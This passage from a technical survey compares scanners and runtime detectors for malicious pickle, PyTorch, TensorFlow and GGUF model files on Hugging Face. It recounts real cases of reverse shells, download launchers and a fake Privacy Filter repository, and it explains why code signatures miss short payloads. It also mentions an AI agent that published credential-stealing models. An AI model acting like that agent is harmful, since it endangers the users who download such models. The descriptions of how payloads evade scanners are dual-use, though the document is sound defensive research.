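The scanners can also disagree. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog's product doesn't flag it as malicious, and vice versa. Hugging Face warns that its import scanner is not foolproof and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

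Part of that documentation is out of date. It says ClamAV doesn't detect pickle attacks, but Cisco has since released signatures for malicious code in models. The same page still describes safetensors as an experiment.

Hugging Face advises the owner of a flagged repository to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository appears safe again. This helps someone who has uploaded an infected file by accident, but it won't stop an attacker who owns the repository. In the recent cases of deliberate attacks, Hugging Face disabled the repositories itself.

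### Where to scan and when to repeat it

A hub can scan files as users upload them. Other organizations can check new uploads themselves or keep their own copy of the hub, as Ant Group did for MalHug. A company with its own copy can scan models before its employees use them, and can repeat the scan without downloading everything again.

The copy takes a lot of storage, though. Zhao and colleagues scanned 179.4 terabytes of models and datasets with MalHug and kept their copy on a server with 256 terabytes of disk space. Faisal reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) that the GGUF repositories on Hugging Face alone held 2.56 petabytes by November 2026, about 14 times as much as MalHug scanned.

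Repeating a scan is useful because a new signature may match an old file. ACME stores the fingerprint of every function in a database, so an analyst can look up a new signature's fingerprints without parsing the packages again. Ohm and colleagues' database for all of npm took up 154 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

It's unclear how often Hugging Face rescans old files. In March 2025, it listed both commits and visits to a repository page as triggers for a scan, but its current documentation mentions only commits. Hugging Face may run other, undocumented scans, but if commits are the only trigger, the hub won't check an unchanged file against new ClamAV signatures.

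Hugging Face's partners seem to cover part of this gap. JFrog scans public models every few hours and continuously updates its database of malicious ones. Protect AI pays outside researchers to report new ways to attack through model files. By April 2025 it had added findings from more than 200 reports to Guardian, which applies them automatically when it scans Hugging Face.

### Scanning time per file

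Static scanners are generally much faster than runtime detectors, which must load each model and often run it. Ali and Case timed ModelShield against four static scanners and DynaHug, another runtime detector, which handles only PyTorch models. The last column of the table uses the mean times to estimate how long one copy of each tool would take to scan 3,273,389 models, not counting downloads.

| Tool | Type | Median (seconds) | Mean (seconds) | Whole hub (days) |
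|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fickling | Static | 0.06 | 0.21 | 8 |
| PickleScan | Static | 0.07 | 3.26 | 124 |
| ModelScan | Static | 2.33 | 3.44 | 130 |
| ModelAudit | Static | 2.45 | 5.60 | 212 |
| DynaHug | Runtime | 3.54 | 9.55 | 362 |
| ModelShield | Runtime | 12.34 | 17.79 | 674 |

For scanning a whole hub, the mean scan time matters more than the median. PickleScan handles a typical model in less than a tenth of a second, but the slowest took about two minutes, and slow models account for most of its total time. Fickling is the fastest, perhaps partly because it stops quickly at file structures it can't read.

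A single copy of ModelShield would need nearly two years to scan the whole hub, but it could probably keep up with new repositories. It can process about 4,856 models a day. Hugging Face grew from about 2.1 million models in January 2026 to 3.27 million in late November, an average of fewer than 4,000 a day. This comparison leaves out changes to existing repositories and the time needed to download each model.

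Runtime scanning also requires software that can load each model. Ali and Case considered it impractical to build a separate environment for every model, so they used five shared ones, which covered 99.8% of the models. Some models in their tests still needed packages that the shared environments lacked.

ACME took about 0.35 seconds to parse an average npm package, but the slowest took 58 minutes. Parsing the packages one at a time would have taken about 137 hours, so Ohm and colleagues must have processed several at once to finish in 48 hours. No one has published comparable timings for a code-signature scan of model files. Matching the fingerprints would probably take much less time than downloading the files and extracting their code.

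### Reporting and removal

Reviewers usually report a file to the hub once they confirm that it is malicious. Ali and Case reported the four samples that they considered real-world malware. One was a reverse shell that had been on Hugging Face for three days and had been downloaded 108 times before ModelShield detected it. Hugging Face removed it within two days. Ali and Case also reported the attacker's server to Amazon, which hosted it, and Amazon took action.

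ModelShield found another of the four within an hour of its upload, but the model already had 126 downloads. Some of these may have come from scanners or other automated programs, since so many people seem unlikely to have chosen an unknown model so quickly. Download counts are therefore a poor measure of how many victims a malicious model had.

Hugging Face has acted quickly in recent cases. On November 24, 2026, JFrog found an AI agent publishing models that stole login credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, although the hub had given no warning about one of the models. The five GGUF models were still online when Düzgün published the findings on November 27. Dobler's *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (2026) reported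 two days later that Hugging Face had blocked them.

In these cases, outside researchers found models that were already available for download. The hub's own scanners presumably stop or flag some malicious files that are never publicly reported, so the cases don't show how well those scanners work overall.

### Sharing between hubs

No model hub appears to have published an arrangement for sharing malicious samples, signatures or removal decisions with other hubs, but some of the necessary information is public. Any hub can run ClamAV with Cisco's signatures or use the open-source scanners. VirusTotal's reports are open to everyone, and Düzgün published YARA rules for the GGUF attacks. Ali and Case published details of every malicious model they detected, with advisories for the four real-world samples.

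It is unclear whether other hubs use any of this. Of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied, only Hugging Face had documented automated scanning. OpenMMLab's maintainers instead review each contribution, which is practical for 16 repositories but not for millions.

Models can spread between hubs more easily than warnings about them. In 2024, OpenCSG added a feature for copying repositories from other sites in bulk, and the hub gained 3,863 repositories with custom code that August. A malicious model copied this way could remain available after the original hub removes it. After Hugging Face disabled all five models from the GGUF attacks, Faisal reported that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service for sharing language models.

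## Where the shared-code assumption fails for model files

Signatures built from past samples can detect a new sample only if it contains some of the same code. Ohm and colleagues had good reason to expect this on npm, where malicious packages tended to share characteristic fragments. They suggested that the packages belonged to the same campaign or that other attackers had copied the code.

The method works on a model hub only if malicious uploads share fragments that are long enough to recognize, absent from harmless uploads, and in the files that the program scans. An analyst who wants to trace the uploads to one attacker must also assume that they share code because they have a common author. No one appears to have tested these conditions directly on model files, so most of the evidence comes from individual attacks and studies of other detectors.

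### Payloads with a single call

The clearest counterexample is a reverse shell that Ali and Case's runtime detector, ModelShield, found on Hugging Face in March 2026. The uploader presented the repository as a version of the language model Qwen2, which should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the model file was only 10.2 kilobytes. The pickle inside made a single call, passing it a one-line shell command that connected the victim's computer to the attacker's server.

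The syntax tree for such a call has only about four nodes (the statement, the call, the function's name and the text), which is very little to recognize. The functions that Ohm and colleagues scanned on npm had about 41 nodes on average, though a typical function is probably smaller, because a few enormous ones inflate the average. The largest had 4.8 million nodes.

ACME's fingerprint also leaves out names and text, the only parts that make this call harmful. Keeping the text wouldn't solve the problem, because the command contains the server's address and the hash would change whenever the address did.

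The npm reverse shell that ACME recognized was much easier to identify than a payload with a single call, because the shell had a surrounding script. Its author had changed the server's address, the port and the module that made the connection, but enough of that script stayed the same for a fingerprint to match.

It's hard to say how common such short payloads are. Excluding `getattr`, about a quarter of the risky function uses that MalHug found in pickle models ran a bare operating-system command. The share may be higher among recent uploads. Of the 41 malicious models on Ali and Case's list, 14 made outside connections or opened remote shells, and some of these just called one of Python's standard network clients, which takes little more than a server name. But most of the 41 look like tests, which don't need long scripts because one call is enough to show that the attack works.

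### Code that harmless models share

A function's name can be weak evidence that a file is malicious. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in model files and 456 in dataset-loading scripts, all harmless. These made up 91.2% of all uses of risky functions in their scan.

A signature generator could easily pick up harmless code of this kind. Suppose an attacker adds the same payload to two models made with Flair, a library for processing text. The two files share the payload and the instructions for rebuilding any Flair model. ACME would keep both as fingerprints unless another cluster or the set of harmless files also contained a Flair model. The resulting signature would match Flair models across the hub.

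Flair is a realistic example because its models already look suspicious. Kellas and colleagues describe one with more than a million downloads that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged for suspicious imports. They had to review the model's operations and then Flair's source code to establish that the imports were normal. Flair is also one of the libraries that turn off PyTorch's default allowlist.

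In the same study, however, Kellas and colleagues found that most of the popular pickle-only repositories they checked used only callables on PyTorch's short default list. The rest used just 36 others between them, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. Less popular models may be more varied, but a set of harmless files covering the main libraries would probably remove most of the shared harmless code. This would be much harder on npm, where packages can contain any code.

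In TensorFlow models, the harmful part can be even harder to separate from ordinary code. Ali and Case tested scanners on four published attacks that misuse legitimate TensorFlow operations. ModelScan flagged two of the attacks and ModelAudit flagged all four, but both tools reported the same findings for harmless models with the same operations. The malicious and harmless models differ in details such as which file an operation reads and where it sends the contents.

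A fragment can also be good evidence that a file is malicious but poor evidence that two files are related. For example, there is no reason for a harmless model to contain a command that opens a reverse shell, but many attackers use similar commands. A signature for finding malicious files can rely on such a command, but a cluster that is supposed to represent one attacker also needs fragments that few other attackers use.

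### Code outside the model file

Sometimes the harmful code is outside the model. In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the uploader copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but added an instruction to run a script called `loader.py` or a Windows batch file. The script displayed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, this led to a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

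HiddenLayer found the malicious code in the script and doesn't mention any in the weights, so a program that scanned only model files would probably have found nothing to match. A safer model format wouldn't have helped either, since users ran the script themselves.

MalHug also found nine malicious dataset loading scripts. One stole login details from the Chrome browser, and another sent information about the user's computer to a remote server. At the time of Zhao and colleagues' scan, Hugging Face's software ran loading scripts by default, although the company planned to require the user's permission. Only 6,578 of the 176,386 datasets had a loading script, so about one script in 730 was malicious. The rate for non-empty model repositories was one in 6,300, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable because many models contain no code.

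The custom Python code that comes with some models is another possible location. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 1.74% of repositories on Hugging Face, 4.65% on ModelScope, and all of those on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab. They ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on these repositories, and none reported anything in the code that could run during loading. The researchers point out that these tools mainly examine serialized model files. There may also have been little malicious code to find.

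ACME's method should suit these scripts better than it suits pickles, because they are ordinary source code, usually with several functions, and an analyst can parse them without extracting anything first. But harmless repositories also copy this code from one another. Siddiq and colleagues note that one major model release can lead to thousands of derivatives. New Hugging Face repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3.

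The paper also describes an attack in which someone copies a legitimate repository, changes its code and uploads the result as an improved version. Nearly every function in the malicious copy would be harmless and also appear in the original. An automatically generated signature would be useful only if the generator could compare the malicious copy with the original or another harmless copy.

In other attacks, the model file contains only a launcher, a short piece of code that downloads the rest. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* analyzes three malicious PyTorch files from one Hugging Face account. Two are 495 bytes long, and each contains a command that downloads a script and runs it without saving it to disk. The two commands differ only in the name of the remote script. The third file, at 1,583 bytes, contains its own script, which checks the computer's processor type, then downloads a program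 from the same Hugging Face repository and runs it. The program lets an attacker control the computer remotely.

That program is 2.9 megabytes, about 6,000 times the size of either launcher. A signature for it wouldn't match any of the three model files. The program was also on the hub, but a scan limited to model formats would skip it. Hugging Face's antivirus scan covers every file, so it could have detected the program.

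The attacker did reuse code. According to Rapid7, the scripts that the two small files download are almost the same as the one inside the third file. But someone who collected the two small files after the attacker's server had gone offline would have had only the short commands, not the scripts.

### Payloads that run after loading

Some malicious models do nothing harmful while they load. Ali and Case classify 22 of their 41 models as acting during loading and 19 as acting during execution, when a program uses the model. A malicious pickle can return an object that runs the payload only when the program calls that object.

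The figure of 19 is probably slightly too high. It includes the fake Qwen2 model, even though the trace shows that its reverse shell started when the program called the loading function. The trace labels the processes that the payload started as execution, and the same may have happened with other models.

The timing of the harmful call does not affect a signature, because the analyst reads the file without running it. It could still make extraction harder for a tool such as MalHug, which relies on the arguments of calls in the pickle. If the program makes the harmful call later, the pickle may contain only the object that the program will use, and the tool has to identify that object as relevant. No published study reports how often extraction fails for this reason.

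Delayed code isn't always difficult to recover, as MalHug's handling of Keras Lambda layers shows.

Attackers can package the same payload in ways that change a file's bytes, which hides the shared code from signatures that match raw bytes. Comparing the extracted code avoids this problem if the tool can open the file.

### Matches without a campaign

Even a long, distinctive match doesn't show that two uploads belong to the same attack, because someone else may have copied the code. Ohm and colleagues gave copying as their second explanation for shared code on npm, and it seems at least as likely on a model hub, where so many of the malicious files are tests.

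Unrelated testers can end up with the same payload because opening the computer's calculator is a common way to show that code has run. JFrog shows a Hugging Face model that does this on a Mac, and Ali and Case mention the Windows calculator among the payloads in PickleBall's malicious set. Two such tests could contain identical commands if they were written for the same operating system.

How model files cluster can depend on what the analyst compares. For example, one account on Ali and Case's list uploaded nine models, and eight of the repository names each mention a different Python function or module. The uploader was apparently testing which of these a scanner would catch. If the files share a template, a fingerprint that ignores function names could group them, while one that includes the names would probably separate them.

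The other account uploaded six models. Five of their names mention the same Python module, each with a different file format. Here, comparing the extracted code could reveal a connection that comparing raw bytes would miss. Either cluster would correctly identify one account's work, but not a campaign against users.

Public attack tools create a similar problem. The program in Rapid7's case came from VShell, which its developer originally made for authorized security testing. Several groups of attackers have since adopted it. The developer has removed the source code from GitHub, but copies and modified versions still circulate, so two uploads that install VShell may have nothing else in common.

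### What else can connect the files

Attackers do reuse their own work on model hubs, but the connection between their files is often easier to see in the command text, server address or account than in the code structure.

In the two small files that Rapid7 analyzed, for example, the structure provides almost no information, but the commands are nearly identical and contact the same server. A YARA rule could match both files by listing the parts that the two commands share and leaving out the name of the remote script.

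ReversingLabs found two malicious models under different Hugging Face accounts in early 2025. Both contained a typical reverse shell that adapted to the victim's operating system. The published indicators list four files from the two repositories and one server address, so all four files probably used the same server. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than a real attack. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of receiving the report.

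One of these models was called "ballr7". Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* noted that the name resembles others JFrog had found earlier, including the account baller423 and star23's model "baller13". The earlier payload also adapted to the operating system. The same person might be responsible, but neither article compares the two scripts, and anyone who had read JFrog's report could have chosen a similar name.

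The evidence in the Privacy Filter case is much stronger. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts that had liked the fake repository had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Some of these accounts followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories on one day in April. All six contained a loader that did almost the same thing as the one in the fake Privacy Filter and fetched its command from the same web page.

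The two versions of the loader had different hashes, so searching for exact copies of one wouldn't have found the other. The shared web address would have connected them immediately. Comparing their code would probably have worked too, since both were complete scripts.

The table compares what remained the same in each case with what changed.

| Case | What remained the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
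| baller423 and star23 | The script | Server address and port |
| Rapid7's two small files | Almost the whole command, including the server | Name of the remote script |
| ReversingLabs' two repositories | Type of payload and probably the server | Account and file hashes |
| Fake Privacy Filter and six earlier repositories | Most of the loader's behavior and the web page it contacted | Account and file hash |

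Shared code alone might have been enough in the first and last cases. In the other two, the server address is the most useful clue.

Server addresses can connect attacks on different kinds of site. A domain used in the Privacy Filter attack also hosted a second malicious program, which contacted a server that other researchers had already linked to a malicious npm package. HiddenLayer concluded that the two campaigns might be linked. Code signatures probably would not have suggested this, because the npm package and the Hugging Face loader were written in different programming languages.

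The fake Privacy Filter fetched its command from a site where anyone can share text publicly. A rule that matched the whole site could also flag harmless scripts, so the full address of the page is a much better indicator.

### How quickly the clues change

An attacker can replace a server address in seconds, sometimes without uploading a new file. The Privacy Filter loader fetched its command from a web page each time it ran, so the attacker could change what the loader did by editing the page. A hub that scans files only when someone modifies the repository wouldn't rescan them after such an edit. HiddenLayer also saw several slightly different versions of the batch file that the command downloaded.

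In other cases, such as the baller423 and star23 models, the address changed between uploads. A rule that matched only one of those addresses would have missed some of the related models.

Some addresses last longer. The six repositories linked to the fake Privacy Filter appeared on April 24, 2026, and the fake was using the same web page as those repositories when HiddenLayer identified it on May 7. The address was therefore useful for at least 13 days, even though the attacker could have changed the command on the page at any time.

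No one appears to have measured how long such indicators typically last on model hubs. Published cases may overstate it, because researchers are more likely to connect uploads when an attacker reuses an address. On npm, malicious packages tended to remain available for about 200 days before anyone found and removed them, according to Ohm and colleagues. If malicious model files go unnoticed for a similar time, many of the addresses in them will be out of date by the time an analyst can write a rule. The rule could still find leftover copies from the same attack, but it would be less likely to catch the attacker's next upload.

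## Comparing signatures with other detectors on the same files

No one appears to have compared signatures generated from groups of related model payloads with other detectors. In the closest study, Ohayon and colleagues ran ready-made antivirus signatures on two labeled sets of model files. The signatures raised few false alarms but missed most of the malicious files. Other kinds of detector catch more, often with more false alarms. But published scores for the same tool on nearly the same files can differ greatly.

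### Antivirus signatures and file hashes

ClamAV detected 3.80% of the malicious files in SafePickle's set (three of 79) and 26.76% of those in PickleBall's. It flagged less than 1% of the benign files in each set. The 26.76% rate matches 19 of 71 files, so it was probably calculated without some of the 82 malicious files that Ohayon and colleagues count in PickleBall's set.

ClamAV may have done better on PickleBall's files because earlier studies had already found most of them, which gave Cisco more time to write signatures. Ohayon and colleagues give the version of the ClamAV program but not the date of its signature database, so it's hard to tell whether the database included Cisco's newer signatures for model files.

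SafePickle also looked up each file's hash on VirusTotal and counted the file as malicious if any antivirus engine had ever flagged it. This caught 7.69% of the malicious files in each set. For SafePickle's own set, the published scores fit four detections among 52 malicious files rather than all 79, probably because VirusTotal had no record of the other 27. Counting those as misses would lower the rate to about 5%. In PickleBall's set, the lookup also flagged 7.2% of the benign files, so a flag there was almost no evidence that a file was malicious.

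A hash lookup can only find exact copies of files that someone has already submitted, and only if at least one engine flagged them.

Uploading the whole file lets the engines examine its contents, but this may not help much. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, uploaded five malicious models from MalHug's collection to VirusTotal, and none of its 64 engines flagged any of them. General antivirus engines may have few signatures for pickles, so these results don't show how well signatures built from known malicious models would work.

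### SafePickle's classifier

SafePickle uses the opcode frequencies of a pickle to predict whether it is malicious. Its best version is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each file. Training on labeled examples gives each tree a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain opcode makes up more than 2% of the file.

The classifier needs no list of dangerous functions and takes less than a millisecond per file, but an analyst still has to extract the code to learn what a flagged file does.

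Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 90.01% on their own files, compared with 62.75% for the best existing scanner. The two scores appear to measure different things, judging by the reported rates. The random forest caught 87.50% of the malicious test files and passed 96.92% of the benign ones, consistent with 14 of 16 malicious files and 126 of 130 benign files. Those 146 files would be about a fifth of the full set, a common size for a test set.

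With those counts, the classifier missed two malicious files and raised four false alarms. F1 can be calculated for either class:

$$F_1(\text{malicious}) = \frac{2 \times 14}{2 \times 14 + 4 + 2} = 82.4\%, \qquad F_1(\text{benign}) = \frac{2 \times 126}{2 \times 126 + 2 + 4} = 97.7\%$$

The average of the two is 90.01%, which equals the published score. Ohayon and colleagues don't give this calculation, but it also reproduces the score for CatBoost, another of their classifiers.

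The other scanners' scores cover only the malicious class. ClamAV's F1 of 7.23%, for example, is consistent with catching three malicious files, missing 76 and raising one false alarm. Averaged over both classes, its F1 would be about 51%, even though it missed almost all the malicious files.

The random forest's 82.4% is still the best score on SafePickle's set, but the test included only 16 malicious files, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 97%.

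A harder test was to train the classifier on SafePickle's files and run it on PickleBall's. It caught 93.0% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the benign ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 81.22%, higher than the 76.09% they give for PickleBall's own loader. But the published rates give an F1 of only 56% to 59% for the malicious class, depending on whether the test included 71 or 82 malicious files, and averaging over both classes doesn't produce 81.22% either. PickleBall's loader therefore probably did better. Even the published 81.22% is below the 86.79% reported for PickleScan, a simple denylist scanner, on the same files.

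The classifier also caught all nine files that Ohayon and colleagues built to evade scanners. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test had no benign files and a classifier that flags two in five benign files will catch some malicious ones by chance.

### PickleBall's allowlists

Kellas and colleagues start from the idea that a harmless pickle needs only the callables that rebuild the expected kind of model. PickleBall works out which callables those are from the library's source code:

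1. It puts the class of model that the library is supposed to load into a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue. If the class specifies a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall allows pickles to import and call that function. It also adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
3. If the class specifies no such function, PickleBall allows pickles to import the class and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
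4. It repeats the second and third steps until the queue is empty.

PickleBall then enforces the allowlist while a model loads. If the pickle imports anything not on the list, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if the placeholder is used. This lets some models load even if they contain leftover training information that the allowlist doesn't cover.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files but also refused 51 of the 252 benign ones. Forty-four of the refusals involved two image-recognition libraries, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11, mostly because their models used inconsistent names for the same code. Eleven of the 16 libraries had no refusals. PyTorch's default allowlist also blocked every malicious file but refused 95 benign ones, including every model from four libraries.

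PickleBall typically generates a library's allowlist in 14 seconds, but someone has to regenerate it when the library changes, and users have to know which library a model belongs to. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyze them properly.

An allowlist suits a user who wants to load a model safely and can accept an occasional refusal. It is less useful for finding malware on a hub, because 38% of the files PickleBall refused in this test were harmless. An attacker might also be able to misuse the callables it permits.

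### Detectors that watch the model run

ModelShield, Ali and Case's detector, wraps the functions that load and run models so it can label each operation. A small program in the Linux kernel records system calls (requests to the operating system) and attaches to each the label of the operation that caused it. ModelShield passes the labels to new processes and threads, so it can separate the model's activity from that of other software.

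It then compares the system calls with its 195 patterns. A pattern for login key theft, for instance, matches only if the model opens a key file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data, in that order. Opening the file isn't enough, because ordinary software sometimes opens sensitive files too. Some patterns also require the steps to involve the same file or network connection, or similar amounts of data.

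These patterns are signatures of behavior, so they can match two scripts that share no code. This helps with detection, but a match provides little evidence about who wrote either script.

On PickleBall's files, ModelShield caught 47 of the 84 malicious files and raised no false alarms. Most of the files it missed did nothing harmful or failed to run. ModelScan, a static scanner, had a higher F1 score in the same test (85.7% against 71.8%) but flagged 16 benign files. F1 gives no special weight to false alarms, although they matter far more on a hub.

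Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. Their detector, RE-MOAT, lists the system activity that harmless models need and flags everything else. They built the list from 600 benign models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. It has only 27 distinct entries because models that use the same framework behave very similarly.

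RE-MOAT's score on PickleBall's files depends heavily on the labels. Digregorio and colleagues removed three files with Windows payloads and relabeled the one malicious file that had no payload, which left 80 malicious files. RE-MOAT missed 21 of them, 18 of which only printed a message or did something similar. The researchers then relabeled all 21 as benign because the files posed no threat to the computer. This gave RE-MOAT a perfect score and raised ModelScan's false alarms from 16 to 35, although neither tool's output had changed.

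The relabeling is reasonable for a detector of harmful behavior. But Digregorio and colleagues did it after inspecting the files, and it turned every file that RE-MOAT had missed into a correct answer. To their credit, they published both sets of results.

### DynaHug and its retest

DynaHug, built by Nambiar and colleagues, also monitors system calls, but it learns normal behavior instead of using a written list. It loads a PyTorch model in an isolated environment and records which system calls occur and how often. A one-class support vector machine then learns a boundary around the benign models in its training data and flags any model outside it. DynaHug uses a separate classifier for each task, such as text generation.

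For text generation, DynaHug caught 2,011 of 2,025 malicious models and flagged one of 2,025 benign ones, for an F1 of 99.63%. Its F1 scores on the other two tasks were about 99%. PickleScan and ModelScan each scored 69%.

Only 25 of the malicious models were real uploads. Nambiar and colleagues made the other 2,000 by inserting payloads into benign models. Half of these each had one of 64 known payloads from MalHug's collection, and the other half each had one of 20 payloads that used less common Python packages. The test therefore had thousands of files but at most about a hundred different payloads.

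The static scanners PickleScan and ModelScan caught all 1,000 models with MalHug payloads but only 44 of the 1,000 whose payloads used less common packages. Those 1,000 models shared just 20 payloads, each appearing about 50 times on average, so the scanners may have recognized only one of them. The misses show a real weakness of denylists, but the scanners' F1 score of 69% depends mostly on how many copies of the unfamiliar payloads the test contained.

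DynaHug trained only on benign models, but Nambiar and colleagues tuned it on some real malicious models and others with MalHug payloads. The final test included the same kinds of model and apparently some of the same files. The models with less common packages are a better test of new payloads, and DynaHug caught 986 of those 1,000.

In Ali and Case's test, by contrast, DynaHug flagged all 336 of PickleBall's files, including the 252 benign ones. They attribute this to using a classifier trained on text-generation models, which made models for other tasks look abnormal. DynaHug could load only nine of the 41 malicious uploads on their own list. It gave the same confidence score to every file it judged, including a benign PyTorch model.

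Identical scores could also mean that the test computer differed too much from the one used for training. Nambiar and colleagues themselves warn that recorded system calls vary with software and hardware. If Ali and Case didn't retrain the classifier on their own machines, their test may understate what DynaHug can do. But the test shows that users can't expect a ready-made classifier to match its published accuracy in a new environment.

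### Scores on PickleBall's files

The table shows results for ten detectors on PickleBall's files. It uses the original labels, apart from the corrections described above for RE-MOAT. The studies excluded slightly different files, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Detector | Tested by | Malicious files caught | Benign files flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal hash lookup | Ohayon and colleagues | 7.7% | 7.2% |
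| ClamAV | Ohayon and colleagues | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| Casey's scanner | Kellas and colleagues | 52.4% | 0% |
| ModelShield | Ali and Case | 56.0% | 0% |
| RE-MOAT | Digregorio and colleagues | 73.8% | 0% |
| SafePickle, trained on other files | Ohayon and colleagues | 93.0% | 39.2% |
| ModelAudit | Ali and Case | 97.6% | 36.1% |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 100% | 20.2% |
| PyTorch's default allowlist | Kellas and colleagues | 100% | 37.7% |
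| DynaHug | Ali and Case | 100% | 100% |

None of the ten detectors caught more than three-quarters of the malicious files without flagging at least a fifth of the benign ones. But the three runtime detectors that raised no false alarms probably look worse here than they should, because many of the files they missed do nothing harmful.

ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling need a separate table because several groups tested them.

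| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious files caught | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelScan | Ali and Case | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelScan | Digregorio and colleagues | 73 of 80 | 16 of 254 |
| ModelScan | Ohayon and colleagues | All | All |
| PickleScan | Ali and Case | 79 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| PickleScan | Ohayon and colleagues | 97.2% | 7.5% |
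| Fickling | Digregorio and colleagues | 80 of 80 | 96 of 254 |
| Fickling | Ohayon and colleagues | 88.2% | 42.9% |
| Fickling | Ali and Case | 2 of 84 | 252 of 252 |

Three groups found that ModelScan flagged 16 benign files, so SafePickle's result is almost certainly the outlier. Ohayon and colleagues used a development version of ModelScan and counted any reported issue as an alert, however minor. Digregorio and colleagues used release 0.8.7, and Ali and Case used 0.8.8. Either the version or the counting rule might have contributed, but ModelScan flagged every file in both of Ohayon and colleagues' sets, which suggests a problem with their setup or with how they read the output. When they ran PickleScan, which works similarly, on PickleBall's files, they got much the same result as Ali and Case.

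Fickling's version is unlikely to explain its results. Ali and Case used a newer release than Digregorio and colleagues but caught only two files with it. The same release caught 33 of the 41 malicious models on their own list, including all 19 plain pickles, so it can detect malicious code.

A better explanation is that Fickling couldn't parse PyTorch archives in Ali and Case's test. Digregorio and colleagues describe a mode in which Fickling checks a pickle while another program loads it. If they used that mode, PyTorch would have opened the archives for Fickling. Ohayon and colleagues apparently left failed scans out of their percentages. On SafePickle's own set, Fickling's scores are consistent with at most 154 of the 727 files having been counted. Its F1 of 62.75%, the best of any existing scanner in that test, therefore seems to exclude most of the files.

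The choice of benign files can affect the false-positive rate as much as the choice of scanner. In SafePickle's test, PickleScan flagged 7.5% of PickleBall's benign files but all 648 of SafePickle's own. In DynaHug's test, it flagged none of the 2,025 benign files. DynaHug's benign set excluded models that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged, so scanners with similar rules were bound to raise few false alarms. SafePickle's set probably includes many benign files that use functions on the denylist. Neither the 0% nor the 100% rate is a good estimate of how often PickleScan raises false alarms on a hub.

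### What a fair test of signatures would need

Signatures need one detection test on new members of known families, which they are meant to find, and another on families held out entirely, so that no sample related to the test files contributes to the signatures. Signatures would probably catch very little in the second test, but the result would show how much of a hub's malware they can't detect. The second test would also make the comparison with classifiers fairer, because a classifier can score well by memorizing a family from its training data.

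None of the tests on model files held out whole families of real uploads. DynaHug's 20 payloads with less common packages come closest. Digregorio and colleagues took a related approach by finishing RE-MOAT's list before they ran any malicious files. They also used older, vulnerable versions of frameworks to imitate previously unseen attacks, and RE-MOAT detected all 31 examples.

A fair test would also build signatures only from samples uploaded before a cutoff date and test them on later uploads. A random split can put a later version of a payload among the known samples and an earlier one in the test, so the signatures are built from information no analyst would have had at the time. Researchers who study other malware have long worked on this problem. Digregorio and colleagues cite *TESSERACT*, a 2019 paper on how the timing and mix of samples can bias malware tests.

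Ali and Case came closest to a test by date when they ran the same scanner versions on PickleBall's older files and on their list of models from 2026. ModelScan's detection rate fell from 89% to 29%, and PickleScan's fell from 94% to 56%. This suggests that scores on old samples can greatly overstate how well a scanner detects newer malicious models. But age may not explain the whole drop, because many of the newer models appear to be deliberate tests of scanners, and the list contains only models that ModelShield caught.

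Near-duplicates need separate treatment because one signature can match many of them. For example, if star23's ten models in MalHug's collection contain nearly the same script, one good signature could raise the detection rate by 11 percentage points. Keeping one sample from each family would show how many different payloads the signatures recognize. Researchers could also report the rate for all files, because a hub needs to remove every copy. None of the groups that tested detectors on model files reports removing near-duplicates from the malicious samples.

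Finally, the benign files should resemble those on a hub in kind and number. Malicious files make up 25% of PickleBall's set, 11% of SafePickle's and half of DynaHug's main test. On Hugging Face, ModelShield found about four malicious models per 10,000 recent uploads. If ModelScan had the same error rates there as on PickleBall's files, then for every 10,000 uploads it would catch three or four malicious models and flag about 635 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct, compared with more than 80% on PickleBall's set.

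Even if a detector flags none of PickleBall's 252 benign files, its false-alarm rate is still very uncertain. A detector with a true rate of 1.2% would have about a 5% chance of achieving that result. On the hub, that rate would produce about 120 false alarms per 10,000 models.

Two groups tested detectors on a realistic mix of files. Ali and Case checked static scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models, and Digregorio and colleagues ran RE-MOAT on 77,974 model files from the same hub. Digregorio's group confirmed that all 23 files RE-MOAT flagged were malicious, which is strong evidence that it raises very few false alarms, at least while models load. The group left out 10,815 files that needed extra software and didn't check the unflagged files by hand, so the scan can't show how many malicious models RE-MOAT missed.
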